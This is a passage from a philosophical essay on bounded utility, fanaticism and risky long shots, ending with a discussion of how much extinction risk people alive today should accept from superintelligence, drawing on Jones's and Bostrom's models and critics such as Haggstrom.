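The dying person should accept five trades and refuse the sixth. That leaves them with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 happy years. Another 900,000 years would add less than a tenth of a point, which is not quite worth the extra risk.

The ceiling also limits how small a chance the devil can persuade a sensible person to accept in a single offer. Someone with one sure year should refuse any chance below 1%, because nothing is worth 100 times as much as that year. Someone with 40 happy years left has about 29 points to lose and should refuse any chance below 29%.

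For any gamble in which no outcome can have a utility above C, the break-even chance is at least (S − R)/(C − R). If the wreck has a utility of 10, this gives the following limits for Marta, whose life is worth 85, and Colin, whose life is worth 15.

| Ceiling on utility | Marta refuses any chance below | Colin refuses any chance below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 0.51% |
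| 10,000 | 0.75% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | 0.0005% |
| None | No limit | No limit |

Marta's limit is always 15 times Colin's, because she has 15 times as much to lose. But a ceiling guarantees only that some chances are too small for her to accept. If the ceiling is very high, she should still accept gambles that most people would think mad.

Concave utility doesn't rule out recklessness, because utility can grow without limit even if each extra year adds less. Suppose utility is the base-ten logarithm of one plus the number of happy years, so that dying tonight is worth 0 and one year about 0.3. A one-in-a-trillion chance still beats the sure year if the prize is a number of years with more than about 300 billion digits. Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's risk function doesn't help either. A cautious person who squares probabilities would treat the final ticket's chance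 as about 4 in 10^44, but if every happy year is worth the same, a prize of 10^50,000 years easily makes up for that.

Beckstead and Thomas object that a ceiling makes people absurdly cautious about very good outcomes, even when no tiny probabilities are involved. They compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails. Someone for whom 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling must choose the first bet, because the extra second matters more to them than all the extra years. On the curve above, a person would choose the first bet once the extra misery exceeded about half a minute, if a miserable moment is as bad as a happy one is good.

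A defender of the ceiling can reply that nobody can picture 10 billion years, let alone 10^80, so our intuitions about the two bets are weak evidence. But this reply also supports the reckless view because, as Beckstead and Thomas observe, our failure to grasp huge prizes may be why recklessness looks so foolish.

People also can't be sure their utility has a ceiling. Suppose Marta is 99% confident in the curve above but gives a 1% chance to the view that every happy year is worth a full point. If she averages the two views by her confidence in them, she should take the final ticket, because 10^50,000 points is still an immense number after it is multiplied by 1% and by the 2 in 10^22 chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result, in which any confidence at all in a reckless view makes a person reckless, but they add that this could equally be a reason not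 to average views in this way. Marta could instead act on whichever view she finds most likely, and keep her ceiling.

### Ignoring tiny chances

In a 1714 letter, Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus proposed the simpler solution of treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2014 and 2019, respectively.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) sets out one of Monton's arguments, which is that people live only once. Nobody lives long enough to repeat a real long shot until the results average out. The dying person would have to buy the devil's final ticket about 5 × 10^21 times to expect a single win, giving up a happy year each time.

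Wilkinson agrees that this is a good reason to refuse long shots with one's own life. He finds it weaker for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people. If they all took good long shots, some of the bets would succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that over a long series of moral choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. Marta can't spread her risk over a series like that, because if a bet wrecks her life, she may well be unable to make another.

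Smith argues that people may ignore very small probabilities because nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Every theory lets people ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, but a practical rule needs a small margin of error, so it must also let them ignore probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error, and so would the one after that, until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also would not let people ignore the devil's 2-in-10^22 chance, because when a gamble has finitely many possible results, that version sets the threshold below the least likely of them.

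A fixed threshold would stop the devil eventually, but not soon enough. A person who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 and values every happy year equally would accept 11,507 trades before refusing, which would leave them with a 99.999% chance of dying that night. They would be as reckless as anyone until their chance reached the threshold, and then so timid that they would prefer one happy year with a chance slightly above 1 in 100,000 to any number of happy years with a chance slightly below it.

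Lowering the threshold lets the devil get further, while raising it would mean ignoring real dangers. On most car journeys, the chance of a fatal crash is already far below 1 in 100,000, so someone who ignored such chances would never wear a seatbelt. They could avoid that result by treating a lifetime of journeys as one choice, but they would then need a rule for which choices to group together.

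The rule also depends on how finely a person divides the possible results. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Someone who counts them separately would ignore them all and see no value in the offer.

A repaired rule, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks the results from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. All the versions of a happy decade are then next to each other in the ranking, so they count together. But the sudden change at the threshold remains. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise rule for ignoring small chances leads either to verdicts as extreme as the reckless person's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

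Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition behind such rules. In one study, people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat even a 1% chance as zero, their intuition that they can ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance is weak evidence that they should.

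### The reckless person's troubles

Recklessness also leads to strange choices, some of which come from an old puzzle called the St Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The player gets 2 points of utility if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one point to the expected utility (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4 and so on), and there are infinitely many possibilities. The gamble therefore has infinite expected utility, although every prize is finite.

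Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm solves the puzzle for prizes that double in money. Beckstead and Thomas show that the puzzle returns for anyone who is reckless, even if they don't maximise expected utility. For a reckless person, an even chance of a large enough prize is better than one happy year for certain. A one-in-four chance of a large enough second prize is better than the first prize for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than every prize it can give.

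Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows how this can leave a person worse off. Suppose a reckless person can choose between two tickets for such a gamble, both based on the same blue coin. The first always gives a better prize than the second. But anyone who takes the first ticket can, after seeing the result, swap their prize for a gamble on a green coin, which has lower prizes than either ticket. Whatever prize they have won, a reckless person will prefer the green gamble. Since they can foresee this, they choose the second ticket, and end up worse off than if they had taken the first and kept their prize.

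A defender of recklessness can answer that nobody will ever face a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, and that good rules may fail in such cases. That is a fair answer for practical decisions, but the reckless person's interest in immense prizes can also affect ordinary decisions.

If a tiny chance of some very long life is better than 100 sure years, the same chance of eternal happiness must be better still. A reckless person must therefore prefer any chance of eternal happiness, however small, to any finite life. The philosopher Blaise Pascal used this reasoning in his wager, in which a chance of heaven outweighs every earthly good. This preference breaks the continuity condition, because no chance of eternal happiness is small enough to be exactly as good as a finite life.

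One reply to Pascal is that other gods might reward the opposite behaviour, so the chances of heaven cancel out. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if they cancelled exactly in every case, so a reckless person would have to keep looking for tiny differences between the chances. Beckstead and Thomas add that such a person might still do sensible things, but for peculiar reasons. For example, a reckless person might give up smoking mainly to improve their chance of being alive when someone discovers how to live for ever, and only secondarily to avoid lung cancer.

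### When the prize is other people's lives

Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, only for moral choices. He describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. He admits his own intuition favours the bednets, but argues that theories consistent with that intuition have worse consequences.

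One of Wilkinson's arguments is that if one gamble is better than another, it should remain better when the value of every outcome is multiplied by the same number. A ceiling on value breaks this rule. On the curve above, a 5% chance of 100 happy years beats one sure year, by 2.5 points to 1, but a 5% chance of 10,000 years loses to 100 sure years, by 5 points to 50. Such a reversal is hard to defend when the prizes are lives saved, because the hundredth person's life matters as much as the first's, but much easier when one person receives all the years and may grow tired of them. Wilkinson accepts such reversals for dollars and apples.

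Beckstead and Thomas have another argument that works best for lives saved. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version would save 10,000, except that in 1% of wins the machinery would fail and save only 999. This looks like a great improvement. The next version would save 100,000 people, or 998 if the machinery failed. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and saves nobody if the machinery fails. If every change is an improvement, a large enough prize can make up for the fall from 10% to 9.9%, which a timid person might deny. The steps are the same with happy years in place of lives, but a person near their ceiling could reasonably refuse one of the steps, because it would give up a year they would enjoy for others that add almost nothing.

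A ceiling on the total value of all lives also makes moral choices depend on remote events. If enough good things happened in distant galaxies long ago, the total would already be close to the ceiling, and transforming the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. A ceiling on the value of one person's life similarly makes another year worth less to someone who has already had many good ones. That is far less strange, and we should expect it if boredom explains the ceiling.

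Accepting the ceiling can even require taking some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that its past was equally good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide ancient horrors. If the past was good, the total is so near the ceiling that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if the horrors happened, the total is low enough that the same benefit to a few people adds much more. The utopians might therefore have to prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

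Tarsney argues that even people who reject recklessness should often take long shots in moral choices. His argument relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that people should prefer one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

Suppose a donor is very unsure how much good there is in the world beyond their influence, such as in the lives of past people and animals. The total could lie anywhere in a range as wide as the value of a trillion human lives. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching any particular total by only about one in a trillion, because it helps only if the world would otherwise fall just short. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving many trillions of lives helps whenever the bet succeeds and the world would otherwise fall short by any amount. For a total in the middle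 of the range, the bet raises the chance by about one in two billion, which is 500 times as much as saving one life does.

If extreme totals are not too rare, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given total, and stochastic dominance requires the donor to choose it. Roughly, its chance of success must exceed the sure benefit divided by the spread of the uncertain total. Tarsney estimates that the real spread is worth at least billions of human lives, so even quite small chances of success could be enough. If the chance is below this threshold, the principle allows the donor to refuse.

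Wilkinson uses the same mathematics against people who reject recklessness. Suppose a donor is mainly uncertain about how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, and would refuse a particular long shot if the answer were known, whatever it was. While the donor doesn't know, stochastic dominance can require accepting the long shot. The donor could spend years on archaeology, knowing from the start that the result would be a refusal. Wilkinson considers this so irrational that it is better to accept the long shot whether or not the donor knows the answer. One could instead conclude that decisions should not depend on the total value of the world, including its ancient history.

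These arguments give the dying person no reason to accept the devil's final ticket. They apply only when the sure benefit is tiny compared with the uncertainty about everything else. For someone who is choosing only for their own sake and otherwise has hours to live, the sure year is almost all they have.

### A limit on caution

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Tarsney argues that nobody can consistently follow the appealing rule that a tiny difference in probability never outweighs a substantial sure benefit. The 2026 book explains why.

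Suppose a lottery gives Marta one of 1,000 equally likely lifespans, all of them thousands of years long. The devil offers to add one happy year to every lifespan if he can take 1,000 years from one of them. If she never lets a one-in-a-thousand chance outweigh a sure extra year, she accepts. He then makes the same offer for each of the other lifespans in turn, and she accepts each time. After 1,000 rounds, every lifespan has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so her prospects are exactly what they were at the start, even though she considered every trade an improvement.

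Bounded utility avoids this circle, but only because it sometimes lets small differences in probability determine the choice. It gives more protection to someone who can keep a good life for certain than to someone whose future is already a gamble. If the latter is very likely to reach a life near the ceiling, a sure benefit will probably add almost nothing to that life, and a slight increase in the chance of reaching it can be worth more.

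Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes to long shots. A person can have bounded utility with a ceiling at any height, or can leave open how far they would go. They cannot rationally prefer a long shot whenever its prize is large enough, because of gambles like the one with the blue and green coins, and they cannot rationally prefer a sure benefit every time, because of the circle. Marta can therefore rationally stop after five trades, and a bolder person can rationally accept all 50,000. The size of the prize alone can't oblige Marta to give up a good life.

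## People alive today and the gamble on superintelligence

Marta's good life will end within a few decades even if she never gambles with it, so she may seem to have less to lose than her present comfort suggests. Whether this should make her bolder depends on whether the gamble offers her money or more life.

### Paying to remove a bullet

The economist Richard Zeckhauser posed a puzzle about someone forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. The player has no heirs, so money is worthless to them if they die. Should they pay more to remove one bullet when the gun holds only one, or when it holds four? Most people would pay more to empty the gun, but under expected utility theory the player should pay more when there are four.

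Let u(w) be the utility of surviving with wealth w, and let death have a utility of 0. With one bullet in the gun, the player has a 5/6 chance of surviving. The most they should pay to remove it is x, where

u(w − x) = (5/6)u(w).

With four bullets, the chance of surviving is 2/6, and removing one raises it to 3/6. The most they should pay is y, where

(3/6)u(w − y) = (2/6)u(w), so u(w − y) = (2/3)u(w).

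The second payment leaves a survivor worse off than the first, so y is larger than x. If a survivor's utility is proportional to their wealth, a player with $300,000 should pay up to $50,000 to remove the only bullet and up to $100,000 to remove one of four.

The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011) reaches a similar result without algebra. Removing both bullets from a gun that holds two saves the player from a one-in-three chance of death. Now suppose the player first tosses a coin and dies if it lands tails. The payment matters only if the coin lands heads, so the player should offer the same amount as before. This game is equivalent to the four-bullet game, in which three bullets that are not for sale kill the player half the time, and otherwise three chambers remain, one of them with a bullet that is for sale. Removing one bullet of four is therefore worth as much as removing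 two of two, which is surely worth more than removing one of one.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Money is worth little to someone who will probably not live to spend it, so a person with a fatal disease may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. The effect disappears if the player values money for their heirs as much as for themselves. People who value safety in itself, as Stefánsson and Bradley think they may, could also have reason to pay extra for an empty gun.

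The reasoning reverses when someone offers the player money to add a bullet. A player with $300,000 should want at least $60,000 to put one bullet in an empty gun, but $150,000 to go from three bullets to four, because they will probably not be alive to enjoy the money. If no amount of money could make their life 50% better, no payment is enough for the fourth bullet. Being likely to die anyway is therefore a good reason to spend money on survival, but not to accept money for a higher risk of death. It can also be a good reason to take a gamble that improves the chance of survival. For example, a patient with a one-in-three chance of living should accept an operation that kills half of those who have it and cures the rest.

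### Richer lives or longer ones

Advanced AI might make people richer and help them survive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of human extinction people should accept for an AI that makes the economy grow much faster.

In his first model, people choose how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The amount Americans pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of that, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should go ahead. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

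How soon that happens depends on how utility curves. If utility is logarithmic, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. The chance of disaster matters just as much. If each year carried a 2% risk, the expected loss would be 12%, and nobody should start, even with logarithmic utility.

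In the second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
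| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a year at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6 on a scale with an upper limit of 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise that utility by only a sixth, and ordinary growth will gradually provide much of the gain anyway. People who already live well should therefore take very little risk to become richer.

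This ceiling limits how good a year can be, not how many years a person can have. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, which makes a life of steady quality worth 1/0.02, or 50, present years. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% risk of losing those 67 years reduces their expected value to 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to about 25%, and faster growth raises that limit slightly.

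The first model also reproduces the difference between Marta and Colin. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average should never switch it on. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards, but rich and poor would have to share the same AI.

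People who should refuse to risk their lives for more money should also be willing to spend money to make themselves safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. (The same slides say that people with a coefficient of 2 or 3 should accept a risk of "2% or less" for faster growth, but the earlier paper gives 4.9% for a coefficient of 2.) Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend on making AI safer averaged about 8% of GDP, even counting only people alive today. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the right amount is far more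 than anyone spends now.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the chance of a longer life as central to the choice. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation will probably survive today and tomorrow, but the disease will kill them before long. Similarly, about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

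Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If it instead killed everyone with probability x, launching it now would raise life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

This is the break-even formula with a wreck valued at 0, a present life at 40 and a win at 1,400. The win is so large that differences between people's present lives barely change the break-even risk, which is 96% for someone with 60 years left and 99% for someone with ten.

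The 97% depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom's formulas give the following limits for a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption | Largest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| The same, but life after launch is twice as good | 99% |
| Only 20 extra years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with the future discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, but life after launch is twice as good | 72% |

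Discounting matters so much because it makes 1,400 years worth only about 33 present years, while an ordinary remaining life is worth 18. Many people care less about their own later years just because they are later, though whether they should is debatable.

People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Bostrom models this with a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics research, which on its own lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. His curve still seems to allow too much risk. He remarks that few people would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining life or dying at once. Someone with his curve would also refuse, but would accept if the risk of death were just under 40%. With the curve whose ceiling stopped the devil's trades, the limit is 69%.

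### How long to wait

Researchers may learn to make superintelligence safer, just as a surgeon may be more skilful next year, so Bostrom asks when to launch it. Waiting could reduce the risk of disaster, but people who die in the meantime would miss the longer life that superintelligence might bring.

In his basic model, the yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. Safety work lowers the risk of disaster at a steady rate r. If the risk is currently P, a short wait reduces it at the rate rP, and it costs people who would have reached a successful launch at the rate m₀(1 − P). Those who wait also enjoy a little ordinary life, which is worth m₁ on the same scale. The best moment to launch comes when

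rP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P), so P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table applies this to an average person with 40 years left and a risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Someone who would accept a 97% risk if the only alternative were never to launch superintelligence should still refuse to launch today at a 50% risk if that risk is falling by 10% a year. It makes sense to wait longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if progress is very fast.

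The other assumptions have a fairly small effect on the wait. In the second row, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens it from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future want that better life sooner. Without discounting, even a life a thousand times better barely changes the timing, which depends almost entirely on the chance of reaching that life. Bostrom finds that the wait is somewhat longer if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

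Present life expectancy matters more. With the same 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, someone with 10 years left should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date for everyone earlier.

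He also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. In many of his fuller models, people do best by developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. This conclusion depends on researchers making fast progress during the pause and on developers waiting for that progress.

### Other ways to live longer

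Some critics object that Bostrom treats superintelligence as almost the only escape from ageing. Ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, might extend lives too. If medicine had a 20% chance of giving people alive today 1,400 years, their remaining life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years instead of 40. The largest risk worth taking in a now-or-never choice would then fall from 97% to 78%. If medicine's chance were 50%, that limit would fall to 49%.

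Bostrom accepts that better medicine would be a reason to wait. If it cut the death rate by nine tenths, an average person facing a 50% risk from superintelligence that falls by 10% a year should wait 32 years instead of nine and launch when the risk is under 2%. But he notes that research on ageing has progressed slowly so far. Critics also mention freezing people's bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, though he points out that hardly anyone chooses this. His doubts about how soon these alternatives will arrive are reasonable, but his main calculations leave out the chance that they will, which directly affects how much people have to lose.

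Losing the gamble could also be worse than death. Powerful people or machines might keep others alive in misery, but Bostrom's basic formula assigns every disaster a value of zero. If a disaster were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the largest acceptable risk would be 49%. A small chance of such an outcome would change the answer much less, but a person who compares superintelligence with surgery should consider more than the risk of dying.

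### One operation for everyone

A heart patient decides for themselves whether to risk an operation, but launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone at once. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have a solid majority's consent.

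Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for the chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, but the patients in Boston who would risk at most 10% for an HIV cure also accepted far less risk than Bostrom's simplest formula would allow. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that people in great danger would spend recklessly because they may die anyway, and that a government spending everyone's money shouldn't simply copy them. The same caution seems right when other people's lives are at stake.

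Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A badly designed pause could push development towards less careful groups, or become permanent. Those are good reasons to think hard about how to slow down, but they don't settle who has the right to accept the risk for everyone else.

His models also count only the interests of people alive today. He grants that a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but says they might want to hurry for hers, so these concerns roughly cancel out. That argument leaves out people who want humanity to continue after they die, and even a modest concern of that kind makes a large difference. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, a person who gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations would wait about 20 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from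 19% to 6%.

Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't think morality is only about the interests of existing people. He wanted to work out one part of a complicated question, and he had already written papers about future generations. That is a legitimate way to do philosophy, but his conclusion can't serve as advice for people who care about their descendants, as most people do.

Concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model with unlimited consumption and a coefficient of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't reduce the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations live longer too. This rise assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could gain the same longer lives more safely by waiting, their descendants would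 have good reason to want them to wait.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Suppose someone offered to kill a random 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Each person would have the same odds as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so the basic model treats the two alike. Most people would find the offer monstrous, and the launch is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no one to have children and carry on what people value.

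Bostrom replies that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would leave some people dead and others with immensely long lives. The first reply is correct, but the objection also applies to his models with waiting. If a 50% risk fell by 5% a year, people would launch at 32%, which gives each of them the same odds as a lottery that kills about a third of humanity to benefit the rest. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is also weaker for developers who would deliberately launch a system they thought might kill everyone. And it would be strange to prefer everyone dying to the inequality a lottery would create.

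Jones acknowledges that his model has the same feature. To an individual, a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population both mean a 10% chance of dying. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the risks his model allows.
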